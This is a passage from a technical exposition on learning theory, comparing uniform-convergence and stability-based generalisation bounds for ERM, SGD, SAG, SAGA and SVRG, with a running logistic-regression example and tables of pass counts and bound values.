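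For convex losses in general, some dependence on d is unavoidable. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Jin, 2017) cites lower bounds by Feldman showing that, in the worst case, uniform convergence to within eps takes order d/eps² examples and the ERM itself needs order d/eps. Linear predictors with bounded weights avoid this dependence. If ‖w‖ is at most B and the loss has slope at most G, V is of order GB/√n for any d. In the running example, G is 20 and the regulariser keeps ‖w_ERM‖ below 11.8, so GB/√n is 0.74, which is still no better than the loss of the zero classifier.

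Uniform convergence also can't give a rate faster than 1/√n, because even at a single fixed w, the average loss on n random examples typically differs from its expected value by an amount on the order of 1/√n.

### Replacing one example

Another argument relies on how little w_ERM depends on any single example. Replace example j with a new one, and let R_n′ be the new training risk. Write w and w′ for the minimisers of R_n and R_n′. Since both functions are mu-strongly convex,

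R_n(w′) − R_n(w) ≥ (mu/2)‖w − w′‖² and R_n′(w) − R_n′(w′) ≥ (mu/2)‖w − w′‖².

Now add the two inequalities. On the left, the losses on the n − 1 shared examples cancel, leaving only the old loss f_j and the new loss f_j′:

mu‖w − w′‖² ≤ (1/n)[f_j(w′) − f_j(w) + f_j′(w) − f_j′(w′)] ≤ (2G/n)‖w − w′‖.

The minimiser therefore moves by at most 2G/(mu n), and the loss on any example changes by at most 2G²/(mu n). A bound like this that holds for every data set and every test example is called uniform stability. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced it and proved the equivalent result for removing one example from a regularised problem.

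The generalisation gap follows by symmetry. Example j is unseen data for w′, so the expected loss of w′ on it is the expected population risk of the ERM. The expected loss of w on the same example is the expected training risk. Hence

E[R(w_ERM) − R_n(w_ERM)] ≤ 2G²/(mu n).

Since R_n(w_ERM) is at most R_n(w*), the expected excess risk of the ERM has the same bound. The number of parameters does not appear.

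In mean estimation, the distance bound can be exact. With f_i(w) = ½‖w − z_i‖² and data points of length r, the only part of the loss that varies with both w and the example is −wᵀz_i, which has slope r. Replacing z_j with −z_j moves the mean by 2r/n, which equals the bound with G = r and mu = 1. The true generalisation gap is sigma²/n, which is at most half of its bound, 2r²/n.

A regulariser shared by all examples cancels in the bracket, so G only has to bound the slope of the remaining loss. In logistic regression, that slope is at most the largest ‖x_i‖, whose square equals 4(L − lambda). With mu = lambda, the bound on the gap becomes 8(kappa − 1)/n. The ratio of kappa to n therefore determines both how fast SAG converges and how much the theorem guarantees on new data. In the running example the bound is 0.8, again too large to be informative. A lambda ten times larger would reduce it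 to 0.08.

However, R includes the regulariser, and a larger lambda makes the regularised problem a worse stand-in for the original one. Compare w_ERM with any classifier of length at most B. The plain logistic loss of w_ERM on new data is worse by at most

lambda B²/2 + 2G²/(lambda n)

in expectation. The best choice, lambda = 2G/(B√n), makes this 2GB/√n. Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, illustrate the difference on synthetic data with 300 features and a fixed lambda of 0.8. The excess of the regularised objective fell roughly as 1/n, but the excess of the plain loss fell only as about 1/√n.

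No similar argument works directly for the number of mistakes, because replacing one training example can flip a prediction and change the count for that prediction by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead use a continuous loss that is 1 for wrong predictions and falls to 0 as a correct prediction becomes more confident. A bound on this loss also bounds the error rate.

### How the optimisation error enters

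The simplest way to extend the result to w_out is to bound its distance from w_ERM. Strong convexity gives ‖w_out − w_ERM‖ ≤ √(2e/mu), so if R has slope at most G,

R(w_out) ≤ R(w_ERM) + G√(2e/mu).

The extra term is at most G²/(mu n) if the training error e is at most G²/(2 mu n²). This limit on e is of order 1/n², far below the statistical error.

The square root comes from allowing R to have its maximum slope at w_ERM. In fact R is nearly flat there if w_ERM is close to w*. When R is L-smooth, ‖∇R(w_ERM)‖² is at most 2L(R(w_ERM) − R(w*)), and expanding R around w_ERM gives

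R(w_out) − R(w*) ≤ 2[R(w_ERM) − R(w*)] + 2 kappa e.

Now e only has to be of order 1/(kappa n).

Sridharan and colleagues remove the factor kappa for linear predictors with a strongly convex regulariser, and they don't need smoothness. Let r = R(w) − R(w*) for some w. By strong convexity, w is within √(2r/mu) of w*, so on any one example the losses of w and w* differ by at most G√(2r/mu), leaving aside the regulariser. The average of n such differences typically strays from its expected value by order G√(r/(mu n)). For some constant c, then,

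r ≤ e + cG√(r/(mu n)) ≤ e + r/2 + c²G²/(2 mu n),

and therefore r ≤ 2e + c²G²/(mu n). An optimisation error of order 1/n is enough. The advantage over plain uniform convergence is that the random fluctuation shrinks as w approaches w*.

Since w_out depends on the sample, the inequality has to hold for all w simultaneously. Sridharan and colleagues group the parameters by their excess risk and use the linear structure to control each group without reference to d. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta over the sample, every w satisfies

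R(w) − R(w*) ≤ 2[R_n(w) − R_n(w_ERM)] + 16G²(32 + log(1/delta))/(mu n).

The constants are so large that, with kappa = 10,000 and delta = 0.01, the last term falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds about 230 million. The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound scales with e than for calculating its value.

For strongly convex losses without linear structure, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, prove a bound of order

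e + (G²/(mu n) + G√(e/mu)) log n log(1/delta).

Here the square root returns, and with it the requirement that e be of order 1/n².

How much the required accuracy matters depends on the optimiser. The table gives the number of passes needed to divide the error by n = 100,000 or by n², calculated from the convergence factors proved for the running example. The SGD row ignores constants.

| Method | Divide error by n | Divide error by n² |
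|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 25 | 51 |
| SAG | 92 | 184 |
| SVRG, original proof | 183 | 365 |
| Gradient descent | 29,000 | 58,000 |
| SGD | 10,000 | 1 billion |

A linearly convergent method needs only twice as many passes to reduce the error from ε to ε², so a crude statistical argument that requires the smaller error is still practical. For SGD, the same reduction turns a long run into an infeasible one. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's argument has the same problem with full gradient descent on non-smooth losses: it requires order n² steps, whereas order log n steps suffice for smooth losses.

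### Growing the sample

Under SAG's guarantee, each pass multiplies the error by exp(−1/8), so dividing the error by n takes 8 log n passes. The total number of gradients is then of order n log n, and each doubling of the data set adds about 5.5 passes. The early passes are wasteful because they use all 100,000 examples to reach an accuracy for which a small fraction would be enough.

Daneshmand, Lucchi and Hofmann (2016), in *Starting Small*, work out how much a smaller sample can help. They use a bound for SAGA that shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per step when n is at least kappa. Over a full pass the factor is about 0.37, which is smaller, and so better, than the 0.635 that Defazio and colleagues proved for the running example. Suppose the statistical error with m examples is 1/m and the initial error is one. After 100,000 steps on the full sample of 100,000 examples, the bound on the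 total error is about 0.37, nearly all of it optimisation error. With 10,000 examples, the same number of steps makes ten passes and the bound falls to 0.00015.

A growing sample does better than any fixed one. If w has optimisation error e on the first m examples, Daneshmand and colleagues show that its expected optimisation error on n examples is at most

e + ((n − m)/n) H(m),

where H(m) is the statistical error of m examples. The penalty is small when most of the larger sample is already in the smaller one.

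Their algorithm starts with kappa examples and adds one every two steps. Two steps are enough because a new example raises the bound by about H(n)/n and lowers the target by up to the same amount, while each SAGA step, at the assumed rate, lowers the bound by H(n)/n. After 2n steps, the optimisation error is at most H(n) plus a remainder from the start of the run, so the step count no longer includes a logarithmic factor. If the same recursion held with SAG's slower rate, each new example would need 16 steps, and the total would be equivalent to 16 passes instead of 92.

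The remainder can be large, though. It is 2 kappa³/n² times the initial excess risk, a factor of 200 in the running example. Under the same assumptions, making 20 passes over the first 10,000 examples would solve this, with no more computation than two passes over the full data. In practice the remainder seems to matter less than the bound suggests. In least-squares simulations with kappa = √n, the error after n steps fell roughly as 1/n.

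Mokhtari and Ribeiro (2017), in *First-Order Adaptive Sample Size Methods to Reduce Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, double the sample instead. At each stage they start from the previous solution and use a regulariser proportional to the statistical error V_n, so small samples get a stronger regulariser and a lower condition number. Each stage only has to reduce the error by a constant factor, so it takes a constant number of passes. The stages use n, n/2, n/4 and so on, which sum to less than 2n. For SVRG, the total is

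4n log_2[3·2^a + (2^a − 1)(2 + (c/2)‖w*‖²)]

gradients, if V_n is proportional to 1/n^a and the regulariser is (cV_n/2)‖w‖². With a = 1 and c‖w*‖² = 2, that is about 13 passes for any n. The count assumes that one round of SVRG with n inner steps halves the error, which Johnson and Zhang's theorem guarantees at this step size only if n is at least 50 kappa.

In an experiment on RCV1 with 10,000 training stories, gradient descent with a growing sample reached a test error of 8 per cent after 55 passes, while ordinary gradient descent had not reached it after 100. The accelerated version with a growing sample reached that error about five times faster than the accelerated version with a fixed sample, close to the predicted factor of log 100 = 4.6. Daneshmand and colleagues tested their method after a single pass on seven data sets with up to five million examples. It generally did very well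 on held-out data, but on RCV1 plain SGD with a constant step beat every other method.

Both analyses define the statistical error as the largest difference between R and R_n over all parameters, and allow it to be of order 1/n. But that difference is normally at least of order 1/√n, as the discussion of uniform convergence showed. For regularised linear predictors, the bound of Sridharan and colleagues can fill this gap, though with larger constants, because it directly controls the excess risk of the old solution on the new examples. *Computational Complexity of Sub-Linear Convergent Algorithms* (2022) extends the growing-sample idea to methods that converge more slowly than linearly.

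### Computing time against statistical error

Bottou and Bousquet split the excess error into three parts: approximation error from the limits of the model, estimation error from the finite sample, and optimisation error from stopping the optimiser early. In a small-scale problem, which is limited by the number of available examples, there is enough time to make the optimisation error negligible. In a large-scale problem, which is limited by computing time, minimising the training loss more accurately leaves less time to process further examples.

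For large-scale problems, "The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning" calculates the time each algorithm takes to reach an excess error of order eps. It assumes that the statistical error is of order ((d/n) log(n/d))^a, with a between 1/2 and 1, and that the time to compute one gradient is proportional to d. The paper predates SAG, so the last row of the table applies the same calculation to SAG's gradient count of (n + kappa) log(1/eps).

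| Method | Time to reach excess error eps |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | d² kappa eps^(−1/a) log²(1/eps) |
| SGD | d nu kappa²/eps |
| SAG or SVRG | d² eps^(−1/a) log²(1/eps) + d kappa log(1/eps) |

The constant nu measures the gradient noise relative to the curvature, and is about d when a logistic model is correct. In that case, with a = 1, SAG is faster than SGD by a factor of about kappa²/log²(1/eps). With a = 1/2, SGD is faster for small eps, because its computing time grows as 1/eps while SAG's grows as 1/eps². Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic algorithms generalise best for a given computing time, although they are the worst optimisers.

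With unlimited data and one billion gradient evaluations, SGD can process a billion examples in one pass. SAG needs 8 log n passes, so it can use only about eight million examples. For strongly convex losses, both have guarantees of order G²/(mu n) in the number of examples n, so the guarantee for SGD is over 100 times better. If only 100,000 examples exist, SGD's single pass uses 100,000 gradient evaluations, and the rest can be used for SAG.

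Even then, the extra passes need a justification. Mokhtari and Ribeiro argue that reducing the optimisation error below the statistical error does not help, because the sum of the two is always at least the statistical error. According to Kakade, for large n, one pass of SGD with averaged iterates and slowly shrinking steps has the same leading error as w_ERM.

Both arguments are about orders of magnitude, and constants can matter in practice. In mean estimation, an output with e = sigma²/(2n), whose deviation from the sample mean is unrelated to the sampling error, has twice the excess risk of the sample mean. Making e a hundred times smaller removes nearly all of the added risk and takes SAG 37 more passes at its guaranteed rate. The user also rarely knows the statistical error in advance, and the worst-case bounds can overstate it badly. In the running example, stopping at the bound of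 0.8 would mean not training at all.

Sometimes the statistical error is much smaller than 1/n. Zhang, Yang and Jin prove that for smooth, strongly convex problems the ERM has excess risk of order 1/(mu n²) + kappa R(w*)/n once n is at least of order kappa d, up to logarithmic factors. If the best attainable risk R(w*) is of order 1/n, the excess risk is of order kappa/n², and stopping at an optimisation error of 1/n would lose most of the accuracy the data allow. For linear predictors, n of order kappa² suffices whatever d is, but in the running example kappa² is 100 million.

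There is a good case for reducing the optimisation error somewhat below the estimated statistical error when data are scarce and the method converges linearly. If fresh data are plentiful, the same computation is better used to process new examples.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Most of these bounds hold on average, so they allow occasional bad outcomes. SAG can do badly because of its random choice of examples or because of the training sample itself, and these two causes need very different treatment.

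Unlucky random draws inside the algorithm are easy to handle. Because the optimisation error e is never negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds a target t by E[e]/t. An expected error of delta·t is therefore enough to reach the target with probability at least 1 − delta. At SAG's guaranteed rate, this takes 8 log(1/delta) more passes than reaching an expected error of t, which is 37 passes for delta = 0.01 and 111 for delta = 10⁻⁶.

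A bad sample is harder to correct for, because more passes over it do not improve it. The excess risk is also non-negative, so Markov's inequality applies, but it multiplies the bound by 1/delta. At delta = 0.01, offsetting that factor takes 100 times as much data. Markov's inequality does not apply to the generalisation gap, which can be negative. One remedy is to train on several separate parts of the data and pick the best result on held-out examples, but the guarantee then covers the selected output and not the ERM on the full sample.

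Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the generalisation gap directly, using the algorithm's uniform stability bound gamma and assuming that losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most about 2 gamma + 1/n, so a standard inequality for functions of independent variables shows that the gap stays close to its average. Their bound shrinks as n grows if gamma is of order 1/n. But when lambda is of order 1/√n, the right order for the plain loss, gamma is also of order 1/√n and the bound no longer shrinks.

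*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) made the first substantial improvement, using a technique from the theory of data privacy. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) then came within logarithmic factors of the best possible result. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and removed one of the logarithms. Its proof repeatedly splits the sample into halves, and the remaining log n arises because each of the log_2 n levels of splitting contributes an error of order gamma. The table compares the four bounds for gamma = 1/√n and delta = 0.01, ignoring constants.

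| Bound | Order | n = 100,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | (gamma √n + 1/√n) √log(1/delta) | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√gamma + 1/√n) √log(1/delta) | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | gamma log n log(n/delta) + √(log(1/delta)/n) | 0.59 | 0.043 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | gamma log n log(1/delta) + √(log(1/delta)/n) | 0.17 | 0.009 |

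The logarithmic factors are large enough that the 2018 bound is still the smallest at n = 100,000, and the later bounds improve on it only for larger samples. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the gap can be of order gamma + 1/√n, so any further improvement can only remove logarithmic factors. Feldman and Vondrák also used their 2019 bound to prove a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors that, with lambda of order log n/√n, the regularised ERM has excess risk of order log(n/delta)/√n with probability at least 1 − delta.

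The 1/√n term in these bounds is unavoidable for the generalisation gap, since even a fixed w has a gap of that order. But strongly convex problems should allow an excess risk of order 1/n, and Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved a bound of order (G²/(mu n)) log n log(1/delta) for the ERM. They compared w_ERM with w* on the same examples, so most of the sampling noise cancels when the two are close, as in the argument for linear predictors. Their result answered, up to the factor log n, a question that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan posed in 2009. For linear predictors, the theorem of Sridharan and colleagues already gave the same rate without the log n.

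A guarantee for SAG has to allow for both an unrepresentative training sample and unlucky random choices by the algorithm. Allowing each a probability of 0.005 adds 42 passes over the data in the running example. The total is then about 135 passes to reduce the training error by a factor of n, as the theorem for linear predictors requires, and about 227 to reduce it by a factor of n², as the theorem for general strongly convex losses requires.

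## Stability analyses of the algorithms themselves

The bounds for w_out so far depend on the algorithm only through its final optimisation error e. They are largest early in training, even though the algorithm has then had little chance to fit individual examples. An alternative is to follow the parameters step by step and bound how far a single training example can move them.

### Two runs of SGD

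Hardt, Recht and Singer analysed the stability of SGD in *Train faster, generalize better*. They compare two runs of SGD with the same starting point and the same random draws, on data sets that differ only in example j. D_k is the distance between the two runs after k steps. Each step has one of two effects on D_k.

- **The draw is a shared example.** Both runs take a gradient step on the same convex function f_i. This changes D_k² by at most −(2 eta/L − eta²) times the squared difference between the two gradients, so the runs cannot move apart if eta ≤ 2/L.
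- **The draw is example j.** The runs use different gradients, each of length at most G, so the distance grows by at most 2 eta G. This happens with probability 1/n.

After T steps, the expected distance is therefore at most 2 eta G T/n, and the expected loss on any example differs by at most 2 eta G²T/n. The symmetry argument used for w_ERM gives the same bound on the expected generalisation gap. The bound starts at zero and grows with eta T, the sum of the step sizes.

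If the losses are mu-strongly convex and eta ≤ 1/L, each step also shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − eta mu. The bound then becomes

(2G²/(mu n)) (1 − (1 − eta mu)^T),

which never exceeds the bound for the exact minimiser. In the running example, that ceiling is 0.8. With eta = 1/L = 0.01, the bound reaches 0.51 after a tenth of a pass and is almost at the ceiling after one pass. With eta = 0.0001, it is 0.08 after one pass and 0.51 after ten.

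Full gradient descent has the same 2 eta G²T/n bound for convex losses, and a linear loss attains it exactly. If every example has loss Gw and the replacement for example j has loss −Gw, the replacement lowers the average slope from G to G(n − 2)/n. After T steps the two runs are 2 eta G T/n apart, so their losses on an example with loss Gw differ by 2 eta G²T/n.

### The trade-off between speed and stability

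*Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, by Chen, Jin and Yu, proves that a method cannot be both very fast and very stable on all convex problems. For any method and L-smooth convex losses on a set of diameter B, there is a distribution on which its expected excess risk after training on n examples is at least B²L/(C√n), where C is a universal constant. The expected excess risk is at most the stability bound plus the optimisation error, so the worst-case values of these two terms must add up to at least the same amount.

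This also limits how fast a stable method can converge. Suppose that after T steps a method has a stability bound of s(T)/n and a worst-case optimisation error that does not depend on n. Then the optimisation error is at least a/√n − s(T)/n for every n, where a = B²L/C. This lower bound is largest at √n = 2s(T)/a, where it equals a²/(4s(T)).

For gradient descent, s(T) is proportional to T, so the error cannot fall faster than 1/T, the method's known rate. For SGD with steps proportional to 1/√k, s(T) is of order √T and the error falls as 1/√T. For Nesterov's accelerated method, s(T) grows as T² and the error falls as 1/T², although Chen, Jin and Yu prove the stability bound only for quadratic losses. A stable method need not be fast. For example, SGD with a fixed step is as stable as gradient descent, but its error stops falling at the noise floor.

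For strongly convex losses, the theorem imposes almost no limit. It requires the stability bound and the optimisation error to add up to at least B²L/(192n), but the stability bound for gradient descent with eta = 1/L is already about 4B²L/n after one step. The optimisation error could be zero from then on without contradicting the theorem. The theorem therefore does not prevent SAG, SAGA or SVRG from converging linearly and generalising as well as w_ERM.

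Chen, Jin and Yu also measured the distance between paired runs of logistic regression on 500 records from a breast-cancer data set, averaging over 50 replacements. The distance grew in proportion to T for gradient descent and SGD, and to T² for Nesterov's method. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 200 features, Nesterov's method began to overfit, and the sum of its measured stability and optimisation error closely followed the test loss. With only 20 features, the optimisation error dominated and stability hardly mattered.

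### Why SVRG is harder to analyse

In SGD, the replaced example has no direct effect until the algorithm draws it, but in SVRG it enters every step through the full gradient ∇R_n(s), with weight 1/n. This direct effect adds only 2ηG/n per step at most. The larger problem is that the two runs soon have different snapshots, s and s′, which they use to correct every step of the next loop.

For a shared example, the triangle inequality gives

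D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + 2 eta L‖s − s′‖ + 2 eta G/n.

Each run starts the loop at its own snapshot, so under this inequality the initial distance between the runs can grow by a factor of 1 + 2 eta L m after m steps. With the settings from the SVRG convergence proof, eta = 1/(10L) and m = 500,000, that factor is about 100,000 per loop. The bound soon becomes useless, even if the runs stay close together.

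Very small steps avoid the problem. With eta = C/(tm) in loop t, for a constant C, the factor for that loop is 1 + 2CL/t, and the product over t loops grows only as t^(2CL). A version of SVRG that estimates gradients from function values has a bound of this form, G²t^(2CL)/n. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Learning Theory of the SVRG*, attribute the bound to Liu, Zhang, Gu and Chen. They object that such steps make convergence extremely slow.

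A rough calculation supports the objection. The step sizes over t loops sum to about C log t. With C = 1/L, the distance to the minimiser along a direction of curvature mu shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/kappa). Reducing it tenfold in the running example would take 10^10,000 loops. Lei and colleagues make the same criticism of a 2024 analysis of SCAFFOLD, a method that adapts SVRG to training across many devices.

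### Bounds that use only the endpoint

Charles and Papailiopoulos avoided the path altogether. Their stability bound, as Lei and colleagues restate it, is of order

G√(e/mu) + G²/(mu n).

The argument applies to any algorithm with optimisation error e. Strong convexity is not essential, because the inequality ‖∇R_n(w)‖² ≥ 2 mu (R_n(w) − R_n(w_ERM)), which the gradient descent proof used, is enough. In the strongly convex case, each run ends within √(2e/mu) of its own minimiser and the two minimisers are at most 2G/(mu n) apart, so the two runs end at most 2√(2e/mu) + 2G/(mu n) apart.

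This bound is weakest at the start of a run, where the step-by-step bound is strongest. In the running example, e can be as large as 0.69 at the start, and the two terms of the form G√(2e/mu) add up to about 470, even though the two runs are still at the same point and the true difference is zero. Their sum falls to 0.8, the level of the bound for w_ERM, only once e is about 0.000002, which takes 28 passes at SAGA's proved rate.

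Meng, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability*, use smoothness to weaken the dependence on √e. They expand the population risk around w_ERM:

R(w_out) − R(w_ERM) ≤ ∇R(w_ERM)ᵀ(w_out − w_ERM) + (L/2)‖w_out − w_ERM‖².

The training gradient is zero at w_ERM, and they show that the population gradient there typically has length of order 1/√n. The first term is therefore of order √(e/(mu n)), which is at most e/mu + 1/n. For a regulariser of strength lambda, they summarise the expected excess risk as of order 1/(lambda n) + e, apart from the error due to the choice of model.

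The summary omits the factor 1/mu that multiplies e. In the experiments lambda is 1/√n, so if the regulariser supplies all the curvature, that factor is of order √n. More seriously, the high-probability bound has a term proportional to 1/(lambda√n), which does not shrink as n grows with this lambda.

Meng and colleagues conclude that SVRG generalises better than gradient descent or SGD in most cases. Their theory supports only the claim that SVRG needs less computation to reduce the optimisation error to the level of the statistical term, which is the same for all three methods. They estimate that if kappa is of order √n, SVRG needs order n log n gradients, gradient descent n^1.5 log n, and SGD n².

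They tested this on linear regression with 20,000 training examples and 100 Gaussian features, on logistic regression with RCV1, and on a small neural network. In all three, the test loss fell along with the training loss. SGD was fast at first but ended up slowest, and SVRG was fastest overall. The differences were smaller for RCV1 and the network than for linear regression, where kappa was about 116.

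SGD's step sizes may explain part of its poor result. For linear regression, the step sizes were 0.032 for gradient descent, 0.005 for SVRG and 0.01/t for SGD. If t counts single steps, as in the paper's formula for SGD, its step sizes add up to only about 0.15 over 100 passes, less than the total for five steps of gradient descent. Decreasing the step size more slowly might have narrowed the difference considerably.

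### Splitting the SVRG step

Lei and colleagues found a way to follow SVRG's path without such tiny steps. They write each step as

w_{t+1} = [w_t − eta ∇f_i(w_t)] + eta b_t, where b_t = ∇f_i(s) − ∇R_n(s).

The bracket is an ordinary SGD step. The correction b_t has mean zero over the random choice of i.

They then track the squared distance between the two runs instead of the distance itself. Expanding the square produces an inner product of w_t − w_t′ with b_t − b_t′, which is zero on average because the algorithm fixes w_t and w_t′ before it draws i. Bounding the distance with the triangle inequality loses this cancellation, because the bound adds up the corrections as if each one pushed the runs directly apart.

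The correction still adds its squared length, and the proof has to keep that under control. Write f_i′ for the losses in the second data set, which equal f_i except when i = j, and let

A(s) = (1/n) Σ‖∇f_i(s) − ∇f_i′(s′)‖².

The expected squared length of b_t − b_t′ is at most A(s), which stays fixed during a loop. Each step therefore adds at most 2 eta² A(s) to the squared distance, plus smaller terms from the SGD part.

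The shared examples make up for this. When the gradients of the two runs differ on a shared example, the SGD step brings the runs closer together, as in the analysis by Hardt and colleagues. Since the next snapshot is a random iterate of the loop, the expected value of A there is its average over the loop. Large gradient differences in a loop thus make the next snapshot worse, but they also reduce the distance between the runs. Lei and colleagues combine the two effects in a Lyapunov function:

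U = ‖w − w′‖² + 2m eta² A(s),

where w and w′ are the parameters at the end of the loop. For eta ≤ 1/(2L), the reduction in distance is at least as large as the increase in the A term that comes from the shared examples. Only the contribution of the replaced example is left.

To bound that contribution, they use the inequality ‖a − b‖² ≤ (1 + p)‖a‖² + (1 + 1/p)‖b‖², which holds for any p > 0. Here a is the old difference between the runs, and b is the step size times the difference between the new gradients. Over one loop,

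E[U_new] ≤ (1 + p/n)^m (E[U_old] + (8L(4 + 1/p) eta²/n) Σ E[R_n(w_t)]).

A small p limits how much the existing distance grows but gives more weight to the new gradients. For T inner steps in total, they choose p = n/T, which keeps the product of the growth factors at or below 2.72.

### Stability without a bound on the slope

The training risk appears in this inequality because Lei and colleagues do not assume that the losses have bounded slope. They assume instead that every loss is non-negative, convex and L-smooth. The argument that bounded the gradient differences in the SVRG convergence proof then gives

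‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2L f_i(w).

An example that the model already fits well therefore has a small gradient, and replacing it has little effect.

Let Delta be the expected squared distance between the outputs of the two runs, averaged over which example changes. This is a weaker notion than uniform stability. If R(w_0) is the population risk at the starting point, the theorem for convex losses is

Delta ≤ (21.8 L eta²/n) [2m R(w_0) + (4 + T/n) Σ E[R_n(w_k)]],

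where the sum runs over all T inner steps. Its effect on the generalisation gap follows from a lemma that also has a free constant. With the best choice of that constant,

E[R(w_out) − R_n(w_out)] ≤ √(2L Delta E[R_n(w_out)]) + L Delta/2.

The result is close to the bound for SGD. When T is much larger than n, √Delta is at most about 1.65 times 2 eta G T/n, where G² is 2L times the average training loss during the run. Variance reduction therefore weakens the stability guarantee only slightly.

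It does not get around the trade-off between speed and stability either. Lei and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and eta ≤ 1/(4L), the average of the inner iterates has an optimisation error of at most

[‖w_0 − w_ERM‖² + 4L m eta² (R_n(w_0) − R_n(w_ERM))]/(2 eta T).

For a fixed loop length, SVRG's error falls as 1/(eta T), and the bound on the distance between the runs grows as eta T/n. Gradient descent has the same rates, but each SVRG step requires far fewer gradients.

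### Excess risk for convex losses

Longer steps reduce the optimisation error faster but also make the runs diverge faster. Lei and colleagues balance the two with T of order n and eta of order 1/√(n R(w_0)). The average of the inner iterates then has expected excess risk of order

√(R(w_0)/n).

The order 1/√n is the best possible for convex problems in general, and the bound improves if the algorithm starts from a good model. However, SGD already has a guarantee of this order after one pass, while SVRG with a single inner loop of length n takes three.

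The constants are also too large for the bounds to be useful in the running example. Suppose the algorithm runs ten loops of 10,000 steps, which require 12 passes, and the training loss averages 0.69 over the run. Even with the best step size, about 0.0007, the bounds on the gap and the optimisation error add up to about 1.9, well above the loss of the zero classifier.

The step size is a more basic limitation, because the recommended choice in optimisation theory is a fixed multiple of 1/L. With eta = 1/(4L), T = n and short loops, the bound on the gap is about seven times the training loss, whatever the value of n. The theorem therefore supports SVRG with steps that shrink as 1/√n, but does not explain good test performance at the fixed step sizes that make it fast.

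### Excess risk for strongly convex losses

In the strongly convex case, Lei and colleagues start each loop at the snapshot, as Johnson and Zhang do. One loop then multiplies the old value of the Lyapunov function by at most 1/(m eta mu − 1), which is one half when m eta mu = 3. The replaced example still adds to the distance in every loop, but strong convexity makes the effect of earlier loops fade.

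They choose

eta = 1/(mu n + 18L), m = 3/(eta mu) = 3(n + 18 kappa),

and run on the order of log_2(mu n) loops. The expected excess risk is then of order

√(log_2(mu n))/(mu n),

with L treated as a constant. In the running example, a loop has 840,000 steps and needs 17.8 passes, counting two gradients per step plus the full gradient. Ten loops reduce the optimisation error by a factor of about mu n = 1,000 and take 178 passes. Storing one number per example, as Johnson and Zhang suggest for linear models, would reduce this to 94.

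The table keeps L = 100 and mu = 0.01 and takes the number of loops to be log_2(mu n), rounded up.

| | n = 100,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.00036 | 0.000085 | 0.000001 |
| Passes per loop | 17.8 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Loops | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Total passes | 178 | 113 | 140 |
| Factor √(log_2(mu n)) in the risk bound | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The total number of passes falls at first because the 18 kappa term becomes negligible. It then grows with log n, by seven passes for each doubling of the data. The growing-sample methods of Daneshmand and colleagues avoid this growth, at least under their assumptions about the statistical error.

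The logarithm in the risk bound is easier to remove. It comes from choosing p = n/T, which puts the factor 4 + T/n into the stability bound, where T/n is of order log n. The proof also works with p = n eta mu/2. Each loop then multiplies the old value of the Lyapunov function by at most 2/3 instead of 1/2, and 4 + T/n becomes 6 + 36 kappa/n. With the same step size and loop length, the excess risk is of order 1/(mu n) whenever kappa is at most of order n. The algorithm still needs order log n passes, because the optimisation error has to fall to the same level.

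In the running example, this change reduces the factor from 88 to 9.6. If the regularised training loss settles at 0.1, the bound on the generalisation gap after ten loops falls from about 1.3 to less than 0.4. The bound for the exact minimiser was 0.8, but it did not assume a low training loss.

The step size again has to shrink as n grows. With eta fixed at 1/(18L) and m eta mu = 3, the bound on Delta is of order 1/(mu n) instead of 1/(mu n)², so the gap bound falls only as 1/√n. At that step size, the endpoint argument gives a tighter bound once the algorithm has nearly converged, because that bound approaches the one for w_ERM.

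### The same argument for SAGA

SAGA corrects each SGD step with stored gradients. Like SVRG's correction, this one has mean zero, so Lei and colleagues use almost the same proof. Their Lyapunov function uses the differences between the gradients in the two runs' tables instead of the differences between the snapshot gradients. For convex losses and eta ≤ 1/(2L), the stability bound is exactly that of SVRG with m = n, as expected, because a table entry lasts n steps on average and a snapshot lasts n steps when m = n.

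For convex losses, the excess risk is again of order √(R(w_0)/n) after order n steps. For strongly convex losses, they set eta = 1/(2 mu n + 12L) and take order n log n steps, which gives an excess risk of order (log n)^(2/3)/(mu n). Choosing p = n eta mu/2 removes the logarithm here as well.

SAGA needs far fewer passes than SVRG to meet these guarantees. In the running example, SAGA's step size is about 0.0003, and each pass multiplies the bound on the squared distance to w_ERM by about 0.73. SAGA therefore takes 22 passes to reduce this bound by a factor of mu n = 1,000, while SVRG takes 178 to reduce its training error by the same factor. For n = 100 million, SAGA takes 28 passes and SVRG takes 140.

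### Paired runs on real data

Lei and colleagues also measured how far apart the runs move in practice. They trained logistic regression without a regulariser on four standard data sets:

| Data set | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| mnist | 60,000 | 780 |
| a9a | 32,561 | 123 |
| w6a | 17,188 | 300 |
| mushrooms | 8,124 | 112 |

In each of 100 repetitions, they drew a random 80 per cent of the examples as a training set and replaced one example to create a second. They then ran the algorithm on both sets from the same starting point and recorded the distance between the resulting parameters.

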